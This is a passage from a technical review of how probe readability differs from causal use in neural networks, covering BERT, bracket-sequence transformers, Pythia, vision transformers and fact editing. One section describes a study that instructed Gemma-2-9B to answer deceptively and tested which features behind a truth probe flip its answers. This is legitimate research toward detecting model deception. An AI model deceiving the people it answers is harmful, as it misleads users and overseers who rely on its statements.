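| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read where phrases start and end, but deleting this information did no harm, while deleting parts of speech did a lot of harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the harm from deletion. Elazar and colleagues concluded that a good probe score does not imply that the network uses the property later on. The results for phrase starts and ends support that conclusion better than the correlation does, because with six data points even a rank correlation of 0.8 would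 not be statistically significant.

Deleting grammatical relations causes the largest drop in the table, but it removes 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and deleting 738 at random causes nearly as large a drop. Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with each word hidden, so that BERT had to guess it from context. Deleting grammatical relations then removed all 768 dimensions. Accuracy was 4.67% whether the deleted directions were chosen or random, so that run is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. Deleting phrase boundaries in the hidden-word experiment lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than deleting random directions did, so BERT may make some use of them when it has to guess.

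A second control checks for collateral damage. Elazar and colleagues gave the correct label back to the network as an extra input and retrained the final step. If the label was all that the network had lost, its accuracy should return. For coarse parts of speech it did, reaching 97%, but for grammatical relations it reached only 74%, so those deletions must have removed something else as well. (Adding the label and retraining without any deletion raises accuracy by 3 or 4 points, which is why some scores end up above the original 94%.)

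The most persuasive evidence about parts of speech is the kind of mistake BERT made after the deletion. In the runs with hidden words, its accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. It began to put content words where grammar calls for function words, for example "rotate" for "and". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the deletion and 3,982 times afterwards. We would expect this if the deletion removed parts of speech, whereas general damage would be less likely to produce such a specific pattern.

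Elazar and colleagues also deleted information about coarse parts of speech from earlier layers and trained new probes on later layers. With the words visible, a deletion in any of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 points. The later layers had made the property readable again from information that the linear deletion left behind. Elazar and colleagues therefore described what they had removed as an approximation of the property and urged caution about causal conclusions.

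### Bracket depth and one attention link

Much of the later work deletes only the few directions that a single probe reads. Bracket sequences are convenient for trying this because researchers can calculate exactly what a network might need to track. In a correct sequence, brackets close in the reverse of their opening order. The depth is the number of brackets still open, so it runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 through the sequence ([{}]). The stack top is the most recently opened bracket that is still open, and it determines which type of closing bracket can come next.

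In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer to predict the next symbol in bracket sequences. When tested on closing brackets at least ten positions after their partners, the networks chose the right type of bracket nearly every time. In four networks trained on harder versions of the task, a linear probe accounted for between 71% and 89% of the variation in nesting depth, but deleting the directions it read had no effect on accuracy.

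At a closing bracket, the second layer's attention head places about 98% of its weight on the stack top. Sharma and colleagues also blocked this link by setting its score to minus infinity before the head computed its weights. Accuracy fell by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random link. They concluded that the network does not need depth, even though a probe can read depth from it, but does need the link to the stack top.

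The second half of this conclusion is very well supported, but the first half needs a qualification, which Sharma and colleagues give in an appendix. An attention head determines how much weight one position gives to others by comparing its query vector with their key vectors, and it computes both from the residual stream. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys, attention to the stack top fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They say that the readable directions therefore help to compute the attention, although their main test found the same kind of direction unnecessary. It is unclear how specific this effect is, because they compare it with the weak effect of deletion in the residual stream rather than with the effect of removing random directions, and the largest of these removals took out 32 of 64 dimensions.

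The two results are easier to reconcile because the probes read the output of the final layer, after the attention head has located its bracket and copied the required information. Deleting depth from that output can show that the last step from activation to answer does not depend on it, but not whether the attention head depended on it earlier.

Some of the deletions by Sharma and colleagues also seem to have missed their target. A probe on the residual stream identified the type of the stack top with 100% accuracy, but deleting the direction it read did far less damage than blocking the link. This may be because the bracket's type was still in the stream after the deletion. Sharma and colleagues conclude instead that the network uses the stack top in its attention pattern rather than in the residual stream. That is less likely, because the residual stream is the only route from the attention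 head to the output. Their own patching experiment confirms that the stream carries what the network needs, since restoring it at the closing bracket just after the second layer's attention brought back the correct answer every time.

### Refitting the probe

It is easy to check whether a deletion has removed a property. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trains a new probe on the activations after the deletion and compares its score with the original probe's. If the new probe does just as well, the property is still there.

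Jiang trained networks of several designs on three tasks: outputting the depth of a bracket sequence, outputting parity (whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even), and keeping track of a series of permutations. After Jiang deleted the probe's direction, a new probe was essentially as accurate as the original. Accuracy stayed at 100% in a transformer trained on depth and went from 98.7% to 98.8% in a network trained on parity. In 58 of the 60 trained networks, it stayed within two percentage points of the original.

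For example, suppose a network writes a label y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first entry. Deleting the probe's direction leaves h′ = (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can recover y exactly from the second entry. The rest of the network fails at its task if it reads the first entry and performs as before if it reads the second. Jiang argues that we can't tell from either outcome whether the network needed y, because y was available throughout.

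This objection is decisive against a drop near zero, which cannot show that the network does without a property that is still available to it. When the drop is large, as in the example, the network fails because it reads y from the first entry and has no way to switch to the second. By this report's definition it *uses* that copy of y, since changing the first entry to −y would reverse its answer. So we can learn something from a large drop about what the existing network reads, as long as deleting other directions of similar size does not cause the same damage. Jiang ran that control, and deleting the other directions had almost no effect. The drop does not show whether the task would be impossible without y, which is Jiang's question.

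To make the property unavailable, Jiang returned to nullspace projection and deleted directions one at a time until no linear probe beat chance or the budget ran out. Jiang reports the damage as a share of what the network could lose:

relative loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

A value of 1 means that the network has fallen to chance. In the small networks trained on parity and permutations, deleting a single direction had cost less than 0.05. Deleting the whole set cost between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of ten combinations of task and design, while equally many random directions cost at most 0.04. (An appendix also lists single-direction losses of 19% and 32% for two of the parity networks, so the contrast may be less sharp than these figures suggest.) Jiang then ran the test on two language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, after training them further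 on the tasks:

| Task | Model | Probe accuracy before | New probe after deletion | Relative loss | Relative loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Pythia-160M | 98.1% | 53.8% | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Parity | Mamba-130M | 98.0% | 63.5% | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Bracket depth | Pythia-160M | 98.5% | 42.0% | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Bracket depth | Mamba-130M | 98.7% | 49.2% | 0.71 | 0.10 |

The result is clear for parity, where the models lose most of their ability and deleting random directions hardly affects them. It is weaker for depth. Deleting up to 256 of 768 dimensions damages Pythia considerably whichever dimensions are chosen, and the new probes still score far above chance, which is about 9% for depth. Only 4 of the 16 runs on these two models reached chance before using up their budget. Jiang treats the measured losses as a lower bound on the losses from full removal. The results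 also varied widely across each model's four training runs, by as much as ±0.35 for Pythia on parity.

After 23 deletions at the last layer of one small network, a new parity probe performed at chance, but the network still solved the task perfectly well. This suggests that the network did not need parity to be linearly readable at that layer. However, little computation remained after that layer to work out the answer again, so the new probe may have missed something that the output step could still read.

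Jiang describes two further checks. First, a probe trained on rescaled activations can point in a direction along which the original activations hardly vary. Mamba's parity probe pointed in such a direction, so deleting it was bound to have little effect, and the measured drop of 0.02% doesn't show whether the network used parity. Second, the probe and the deletion have to act on the same vector. For one family of models, a standard software library returns the last layer's activation after a normalisation step, but a deletion usually acts before that step.

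### Comparing the two bracket studies

Jiang's finding that depth is essential does not overturn Sharma and colleagues' finding that it is unnecessary, because the two studies gave their networks different tasks. Jiang trained networks to output depth itself, so depth has to be present by the last layer in a form that the output step can read, and deleting it thoroughly is bound to hurt performance.

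Sharma and colleagues trained networks to predict the next bracket. In their sequences, depth changes the set of allowed symbols only when no bracket is open or the sequence has reached its maximum depth. They measured accuracy by whether the network closes with the right *type* of bracket, which depends on the top of the stack and not on the depth, so a network could ignore depth and still get a perfect score.

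In one of Jiang's control experiments, how well a probe could read the bracket type depended on what the network was trained to output. Jiang trained some transformers to output the type of the bracket at the top of the stack and others to output the depth, using the same bracket sequences for both. Jiang then probed all of them for the type, on test examples where counting brackets doesn't help and guessing scores 50%. At the third of four layers, probes scored 96% on the networks trained on type and 54% on those trained on depth.

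Jiang's refit check weakens what Sharma and colleagues infer from their deletions. They report no such check, so depth may have remained readable after they deleted its directions. Their conclusion about depth could still be right. Testing it properly would require deleting depth before the second layer's attention, in a network trained to predict brackets, and confirming with a new probe that depth was no longer readable.

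### Choosing the direction by covariance

When information survives deletion, the reason is often that the probe's own direction is the wrong one to delete. This is a simpler explanation than the one Jiang's example might suggest, which is that networks store many copies of the information.

Suppose an activation is h = (y + n, n), where y is a label of +1 or −1 and n is random noise with a standard normal distribution. Only the first entry depends on the label. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first, which cancels the noise and leaves y, so its direction is (1, −1). Deleting that direction leaves (n + y/2, n + y/2), from which a new probe can still guess the label with 69% accuracy. Deleting the direction (1, 0) instead leaves (0, n), which contains no information about the label.

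The mean activation is (1, 0) when y is +1 and (−1, 0) when y is −1, so the label moves the activation along (1, 0) on average. In general, the direction to delete is the covariance between the activation and the label, Cov(h, y). For a label with two values, this always points along the difference between the two class means. A probe's direction w also depends on which noise it helps to cancel. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the covariance between h and the probe's reading w·h is Σw. In the example, Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so Σw = (1, 0), which is the direction to delete. In Jiang's example, h = (y, y), the class means differ along (1, 1), and deleting that one direction leaves (0, 0).

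If two classes have the same mean activation, a linear probe does best by giving every input the same score. Any weighted sum of the entries has the same average in both classes, and because the usual training losses are convex, spreading scores out around an average can never give a lower average loss than using the average itself. If the means differ, some weighted sum does carry usable information. EleutherAI's *diff in means* states that, for a two-valued property, neutralising the difference between the class means is both necessary and sufficient to erase everything linearly available.

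*LEACE* (2023) turns this into a general method. It makes the covariance between the activations and the labels exactly zero while changing the activations as little as possible on average. For k possible labels, it removes at most k − 1 directions, so one is enough for parity and ten are enough for a depth with eleven possible values. Nullspace projection removed up to 256 directions in Jiang's language models and still didn't finish. Part of the damage from deleting random directions in the depth experiments comes from deleting so many.

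*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one projection along the difference in means guarded against linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection, and disturbed the remaining information less. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated amnesic probing with the newer methods. In two of its three cases, random deletions damaged the main task more than nullspace projection did, so nullspace projection gave no evidence there that the network used the property. This did not happen with mean projection or LEACE.

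Equal class means guarantee that a linear probe can't lower its average loss, but they don't guarantee chance accuracy, because a straight line may still separate the classes better than chance. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about scores that measure how well a probe ranks pairs of examples. Refitting a probe after a covariance-based deletion is therefore still worthwhile, using the same measure as for the original probe.

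### A truth probe in a language model

The difference between a probe's weights and what the activations contain also appears in larger models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that separates true statements from false ones in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B. They instructed the model to answer deceptively, showed it factual statements, and recorded whether removing parts of an activation at layer 20 reversed its preference between "True" and "False".

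Tiwari and colleagues divided the activation into parts with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates an activation as a weighted sum of fixed directions, called features, most of which are inactive on any given input. If feature i has direction dᵢ and strength fᵢ, the probe's reading is approximately the sum of fᵢ(w·dᵢ) over all features. They picked 16 features by each of several rules and removed them.

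| How they chose the 16 features | Answers that flipped | Relative change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's reading, including strength | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Aligned with the probe and influential on the answer | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Most influential on the answer by gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

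Choosing features by their alignment with the probe, w·dᵢ, is a poor guide to behaviour. The rule that also accounts for how strongly each feature is active does almost three times as well. As with deletion by covariance, a researcher has to consider the activations as well as the probe's weights.

The title suggests a sharper separation between probe and behaviour than these results support. In a comparable run, deleting the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, about as many as deleting the best set of features. So the probe's direction does affect behaviour, and the flaw is in ranking features by alignment alone. Tiwari and colleagues make this point too, and note that they tested mainly one model at one layer.

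Tiwari and colleagues removed the features in the second row by setting them to zero. In a sample of 800 statements, this changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. They take this consistency as a sign that the features carry evidence for "True", but setting features to zero could produce the same pattern even if they don't distinguish true statements from false ones. If a feature is usually active and pushes towards "True", setting it to zero pushes every answer towards "False". Replacing each feature with its average value would keep that constant push and remove only the variation between statements, so it would be a better test of whether the model uses information about truth.

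### Complete and selective erasure

A deletion should remove all of the target property and leave everything else unchanged. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) call these requirements completeness and selectivity, and measure both. They test BERT on choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The deletion should remove information about whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural, but preserve that information for the noun nearer the verb ("keys").

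They train separate validation probes for the two properties and apply them to the altered activation. When the intervention is a deletion, the validation probe for the target should become completely uncertain. If k is the number of possible values, completeness is

C = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) × distance between the probe's probabilities and equal probabilities

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. With two values, a probe that still gives one value 90% is 0.4 away from an even split, so the deletion scores 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. When the intervention swaps singular for plural, the target is instead a probability of 100% for the new value. Selectivity measures how little the other property's probe changes, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability combines the two scores as 2CS / (C + S), which is low if either score is low.

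| Method at BERT's last layer | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nullspace projection (deletion) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| AlterRep (linear swap) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (nonlinear swap) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Once an intervention is strong enough, making it stronger improves completeness but reduces selectivity. No method did well on both at every layer. AlterRep was the most reliable in BERT's last three layers, while nonlinear methods did better in the first nine, perhaps because the earlier layers encode grammatical number less linearly. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that a newer method achieved perfect completeness on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and on the much smaller Pythia-70M, but an older method was more selective on one group of sentences.

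Nullspace projection and AlterRep, the methods in the first two rows, get different results with the same classifiers. Nullspace projection removes what the classifiers read, while AlterRep pushes the activation to the other side of their boundaries. Canby and colleagues suggest that deletion does badly because it produces activations that correspond to no possible input. An English noun can be singular or plural, for example, but it can't lack number altogether. The validation probes were not trained on such activations, so their outputs may be unpredictable.

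Their completeness score can't distinguish that problem from a failure to erase. A score of 0.33 means the validation probe still gave one value a probability of about 83% on average, but the score doesn't depend on whether that value was correct. If a probe was confident but wrong half the time, its predictions would contain no information about the subject, but the deletion would still look incomplete.

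A refit check doesn't have this weakness, because it trains a new probe on the altered activations and tests whether that probe is right. But a validation probe trained on ordinary activations is more like the network's later layers, which also learned from ordinary activations and can't adjust to the deletion. A refitted probe can pick up traces that those layers can't read. Canby and colleagues make this objection to earlier criticisms of deletion, which tested whether further training could recover a property rather than whether the existing network used it. If a refitted probe can't recover the property, we can be more confident that the information is linearly unavailable, but if it can, the network may or may not be able to use what is left.

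A swap can sometimes avoid the difficulty. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to convert a number N into base B and report the digit at position D. For 255 in base 16, the digit at position 0 is 15. The obvious method is to divide N by B^D, round down, and take the remainder after dividing by B. Probes at the token for D accounted for 96% of the variation in the quotient N/B^D, which made it look as though the networks were following this method.

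Darade and Thorat then replaced what the output positions received by attention from the D token with what they would have received from it in another prompt. When the other prompt had a different D, 99.8% of answers changed to match it. When it had a different N or B instead, no answers changed. If the output had been using the quotient from this token, changing N would have changed the answer. The quotient was therefore readable at the token, but only D was passed on to the output. The experiment showed this without erasing the quotient, but it covers only this route, and the networks might have used a quotient from somewhere else. A search for a small set of attention links that could do the task found that N, B and D mostly travelled separately to the output.

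### Properties that a linear probe cannot read

All the successful deletions above hide information only from linear probes. After nullspace projection, for example, a neural network still recovered gender with 85% accuracy. If later layers can use the remaining information, the network being studied may keep working after a deletion that passes a linear refit check, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that it never used the property.

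Deletion tests can be badly wrong, as in the earlier example h = (s, s·y), where the network multiplies a random sign s by s·y to get y. The network gets every answer from this activation. But the mean activation is (0, 0) for both labels, so the activation's covariance with y is zero and a covariance-based method deletes nothing. Logistic regression still can't predict the label and the network still answers correctly, so the test wrongly suggests that the network can solve its task without y. Deleting the second entry would remove y completely, but a linear probe wouldn't identify that entry.

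The label becomes easy to read if we sort the inputs by s. The second entry is y when s is +1 and −y when s is −1. Something similar can happen in real data when a property takes a different form in different contexts. Ravfogel and colleagues note that gender might be unreadable across a whole set of biographies and still be readable among the nurses alone. They reduce the problem by training each round's classifier within a single profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also distinguishes erasure over a whole dataset from erasure within each class of the main task. If the property has two values and the contexts are known, a researcher can check the difference in means within each context, but the relevant contexts are not always known in advance.

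More general methods train nonlinear probes and try to change the activations so that those probes fail. *Shielded Representations* (2023) extends nullspace projection in this way. It trains a small neural network to predict the property, uses that network's gradient to move each activation to a point where the prediction is evenly balanced, and repeats the process. A different kind of probe may still succeed. Jiang cites an attempt from 2022 in which protection against one nonlinear probe did not carry over to another, and regards complete removal as an open problem. In Jiang's own networks, nonlinear probes did hardly better than linear ones at the layers of interest *before* any deletion, but this doesn't show what they could recover afterwards.

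For many properties, no method could also achieve complete erasure while remaining selective. The depth of a bracket sequence is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, so nobody can make depth unreadable to every probe while leaving both counts intact. Similarly, a sufficiently powerful probe of BERT can work out a word's part of speech from the sentence, and to prevent this a researcher would have to remove much of the sentence itself. A deletion that leaves the words in place can therefore make the property unreadable only to some chosen family of probes. For a test of whether the network used the property, that family should include whatever the network's later layers can compute, but researchers do not yet have a way to specify it.

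## Are the most readable layers also the most influential?

Researchers often run the same test at every layer of a network and plot the results against depth. A probe's curve and an intervention's curve can peak at different depths, even for the same property in the same network, so the peak of one curve doesn't by itself show where the network handles the property.

### A vision transformer that counts

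Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared the two curves in a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens, with an activation for each patch at every layer. It has one extra position, the CLS token, which corresponds to no part of the image. Attention moves information from the patches into this position, and in the standard design the final classifier uses only the activation there.

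A 12-layer model was fine-tuned to output the number of black shapes in an image, from 1 to 10. Each shape was either a square that filled one patch or a rectangle that filled three. By the end of training, the model made no mistakes, even on test images.

The main experiments use a clean image with two shapes, A and B, and a corrupted image with A alone. Huang and Chang copied activations between the two runs, one layer at a time:

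1. B's patches, from the clean run into the corrupted run.
2. The empty patches at B's location, from the corrupted run into the clean run.
3. A's patch, from the clean run into the corrupted run.
4. A's patch, from the corrupted run into the clean run.
5. The CLS token, from the clean run into the corrupted run.
6. The CLS token, from the corrupted run into the clean run.

After each copy, they measured the gap between the logits for "2" and "1". They also trained linear probes to read the count from the CLS token, a randomly chosen object patch and a randomly chosen background patch.

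| | Early layers | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the count from an object patch | Poor | Weak but improving | Above 90% |
| Copying B's patches, or the empty ones | Changes the answer | Little or no effect | No effect |
| Copying A's patch | No effect | Changes the answer | No effect |
| Reading the count from the CLS token | Poor | Rises above 90% | High |
| Copying the CLS token | No effect | No effect | Changes the answer |

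Some of these results follow from the experiment's design. Before the first layer, the two runs differ only at B's location, so copying B's patches turns the corrupted run into the clean one and must change the answer. After the last layer, the classifier uses only the CLS token, so copying an object patch can't affect the answer. The count is still easy to read from the object patches at that point, and even from empty background patches, but no later step uses those patches.

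In experiments 3 and 4, both images contain A, so its activation starts out the same in both runs and copying it at that stage has no effect. In the middle layers, copying it from the clean run changed the answer from 1 to 2, and copying it from the corrupted run changed the answer from 2 to 1. By then, attention must have moved information about B into A's position, and later layers must have read it from there.

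A's patch can change the answer even though a probe can barely read the count from it. One reason is that the probe has to tell ten counts apart, whereas a vague signal that the image contains more shapes is enough to turn a 1 into a 2. Huang and Chang's larger examples support this explanation. In one, the clean image had a rectangle and three squares, and the corrupted version had only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's activation from the clean run raised the answer from 1 to 2 in layers 6 to 8 (counting from 0), but not to 4. Copying one of the squares as well raised it to 3 in layers 6 and 7. Copying the rectangle with any two squares never produced a 4.

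The low probe scores may also reflect a shortage of data. With a quarter of the 1,000 images held out for testing, each probe had about 750 training examples, and each example was an activation of 768 numbers. That was enough in the final layers, where the probes did well, but a weaker or more scattered signal might need more examples.

Huang and Chang saw the same general pattern in 20 pairs of artificial images, all tested on one checkpoint of one model. These results show that the most readable layers are not always the most influential, but they provide little evidence about how often this happens.

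### Information on its way to the CLS token

Huang and Chang attribute the mismatch to the movement of information between positions. They suggest that in the middle layers, attention is still moving information from the object patches to the CLS token, so changing a patch changes what the token receives. The CLS token already holds a fairly accurate count, but attention is still updating it, so a value copied into it doesn't last. By the final layers, attention has stopped carrying the count from the patches, and only the CLS token matters. They call this account preliminary.

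The account fits the results but doesn't explain how later writing cancels the copied count. Since attention can't erase what is already in the residual stream, the later layers might add a much larger signal, or they might add a correction that depends on the copied value, as component B did in the adding network. The later layers also may never use the direction in which the middle layers write the count. An experimenter could test for a correction by copying the CLS token and holding all later writes to it at their original values. If the answer then changed, the later layers had been correcting the copied count.

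Blocking attention from the object patches to the CLS token, one layer at a time, would test the rest of the account. If the account is right, blocking should do the most damage in the layers just before the object patches lose their influence. Sharma and colleagues did something similar with the link between a closing bracket and its matching opening bracket.

### Readability and influence during training

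*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) compares the two measures over the course of training in Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies saved along the way. Xun tested six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points between step 1,000 and step 143,000. Xun used four kinds of task, some of which added distracting cues or had a right answer that conflicted with what the model would normally predict.

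For each combination, Xun trained a linear probe and scored it by the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes scored at least 0.990 at every size from step 1,000 onwards. Xun then added the probe's direction to the activation at one site,

h′ = h + λw

where w has length 1 and λ sets the strength. The outcome was the average change in the right answer's logit relative to its strongest rival. Xun compared this with the effects of random directions of the same length and expressed the difference as z, the number of standard deviations from their mean.

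In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, z was between −2 and 2. The results for the 12-billion-parameter model are typical. The middle column shows scores for the model's own answers, on the same 0.5-to-1 scale as the probes.

| Training step | Model's own answers | Effect of adding the probe's direction (z) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.524 | −0.12 |
| 2,000 | 0.512 | −2.43 |
| 4,000 | 0.632 | +0.63 |
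| 8,000 | 0.561 | +2.49 |
| 16,000 | 0.662 | −0.31 |
| 32,000 | 0.752 | +1.04 |
| 64,000 | 0.815 | −0.06 |
| 143,000 | 0.909 | −0.56 |

At step 1,000 a probe can already read the property almost perfectly, but the model can hardly do the task, so there is little behaviour for the property to influence. A probe that does this well so early may be reading something simple in the prompts' wording. The later rows are more interesting because the model does the task well by then, but the added direction still has no detectable effect.

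The single positive result, at step 8,000, may well be noise. Even if no direction had any effect, about two of 48 scores would fall outside the range from −2 to 2 by chance. The four significant negative results are harder to attribute to chance because they all come from the first 2,000 steps, when all 12 scores across the six models are negative. Pushing along the probe's direction that early seems to make answers slightly worse.

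Xun's subtitle says that representations "Become Readable Before They Become Causal", which goes further than the data. Apart from that one isolated score, the experiment never detected a positive influence, so it can't show when influence begins. Xun reports that readability came first in all 11 cases in one analysis of event order, but by definition that group includes only cases whose milestones occurred in the expected order.

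### What a failed push can show

Adding a direction at a site tests sufficiency, meaning whether that push is enough to move the output. A null result doesn't rule out that the network uses the property. One reason, in Xun's experiment, is limited precision. The largest effect in the study was 0.016 logits, while the typical effect of a random direction was 0.029 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model and 0.033 in the largest. Xun counts any effect below this noise floor as unresolved, so the experiment can't distinguish a small effect from none in the two largest models.

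The size of the push is another problem. Xun measured how far activations normally extend along the probe's direction, and in the largest model this grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training. A push of length 1 is therefore about 26 times the usual extent at the start and less than half of it at the end. Xun found no effect at other strengths either, and takes the growth as evidence that the network uses the property less and less while representing it more and more strongly. This argument relies on the ratio of the push's effect to the usual extent, but if the effect stays near zero while the extent grows 57-fold, that ratio falls whether or not the network uses the property.

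The probe's direction may also be the wrong one to intervene along. In the earlier example h = (y + n, n), with label y and noise n, the best probe's direction is proportional to (1, −1). Suppose the network answers with the sign of the sum of the entries, y + 2n. It uses the label, though the noise limits its accuracy to 69%. Adding any multiple of (1, −1) leaves the sum unchanged, so it has no effect on the answer. Adding (1, 0), the direction in which the class means differ, raises the sum and can change the answer.

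*Stories in Space* (2026) reports a similar contrast in Llama-3.1-8B. Its probes predicted how the model would rate a story for emotions such as happiness. Adding a probe's weights at one layer didn't change the model's ratings, but adding the difference between class means at one layer did. Adding probe weights across seven layers also changed the ratings. After the single-layer addition, probes detected the change at that layer but not a few layers later, which the paper attributes to the model repairing itself. That may be right, but each later probe measures its own direction, so the added vector could still have been present in directions those probes didn't measure.

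Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, asked models who leaves in sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave" (John) and "John told Mary to leave" (Mary). The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, answered only 25% of the "promised" type correctly, although a probe reached 90%. Adding the probe's direction at its best layer, 16, changed none of the answers they checked. Whole-activation patching, which copies activations from other sentences, did help. At layer 26, copying from sentences the model had answered correctly fixed 37 percentage points more of the wrong answers than copying from sentences it had answered wrongly.

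Lu and colleagues found the same ten-layer gap in a larger instruction-tuned model, but in two models without instruction tuning, the best layer for patching was within two layers of the probe's best layer. They conclude that instruction tuning moves the influential form of the information to later layers. The evidence for this is weak because they used only 48 sentences and could not have found an earlier peak, since they patched only from the probe's best layer onwards. In the smaller models, the probes also did much worse on verbs absent from their training data, so the probe's peak may partly mark the layer where the verb is easiest to identify.

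Xun defends the single push as a deliberately simple test that works the same way at every model size and checkpoint. That's reasonable for testing whether a direction that is good for reading is also good for steering. Xun's results, like those of *Stories in Space*, suggest that it isn't necessarily.

### The best layer to edit

Even a layer with a large causal effect may be a poor guide to where a change will work best. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of denoising. The method adds noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", and then restores some activations from the clean run. The effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

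tracing effect = (P(restored) − P(noised)) / (P(clean) − P(noised))

P is the probability of the right answer. Hase and colleagues restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time. They then used ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one MLP, and measured how much each edit raised the probability of a chosen false answer.

If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, edits should work better at layers with larger tracing effects. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

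These percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation comes from that layer and there was little left for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues' conclusion holds up well in their other tests, which covered three more editing methods and four more goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained less of the variation, about 59% on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

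"Does Localization Inform Editing?" suggests that many layers could store a given fact, and that some happen to. Information builds up in the residual stream, so an edit at one layer can override what several others contribute. Tracing shows which layers carry the information during a run, but an editor needs to know where changing the weights can override it.

Tracing was more useful for choosing a position than for choosing a layer. It pointed to the last token of the subject, and Hase and colleagues note that edits work better there on average. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the same in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced region but didn't match it, so they chose layers by trying them. The traced layer can also depend on the prompt's wording,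 as in *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), where tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20.

### Agreement and disagreement in multimodal models

In some models, readability and influence do seem to peak at the same layers. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on both text and images. For each model, they found the direction between its average text representation and its average image representation, then removed that direction while the model answered text-only questions.

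In Chameleon-7B, removing the direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy on navigation problems by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on logic problems by 5.6 points. No other single layer had a larger effect. A probe limited to that one direction also did best at layer 5, where it distinguished navigation problems from logic problems with 100% accuracy.

The probe results are consistent with the layer that the removal experiment identified, but they don't identify it on their own. The one-direction probe stayed near its peak through layer 15, and an unrestricted probe scored 100% at every layer, probably because the two kinds of problem use different words. Random directions separated the two kinds of problem almost as well as the chosen direction did at layer 5.

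BAGEL, another model in the study, takes in images through one route for understanding and another for generation. A probe at layer 27 that used the understanding route's direction told the two kinds of problem apart with 73% accuracy, clearly better than random directions. Removing part of that direction across the late layers did not hurt performance on spatial problems more than the controls (the difference was 7.3 points the other way and not statistically significant). Removing half of the *generation* route's direction, however, hurt performance on spatial problems by 16.8 points more than the controls.

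Zhang and colleagues conclude that a probe can read the understanding direction, but that changing the direction does not selectively affect spatial reasoning. Their test covers only selective effects because it subtracts one drop from another, which hides any damage the two share. The null result also came from removing only 30% of the direction, which leaves a one-direction probe with the same information on a smaller scale. Removing half gave a similar result. The probe also read the type of problem rather than the positions and movements needed to solve it.

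### What a layerwise plot can locate

A probe's curve shows the depth at which a property becomes readable at one position, which need not be where the network computes it. A patching curve shows the layers at which changing a position can still change the answer. Its ends are often fixed in advance by where the inputs differ and where the output is read, so the useful information is in between. In the counting model, object patches lose their influence in the later layers and the CLS token gains influence near the end. The handover must happen around there, and seeing it requires the curves for both positions. But the last layer at which patching works is not necessarily where the network counts, just as the layer with the largest tracing effect is not necessarily the best one to edit.

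Comparing the curves also requires the probe and the intervention to use the same vector, and Jiang found that software conventions can prevent this. Even when the vectors match, layer 15 itself may contribute little to a peak at layer 15, because probes and patches on the residual stream both use the sum of everything written to it so far. Skipping a layer removes only what that layer adds.

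## What does it show when a network still works with a layer skipped?

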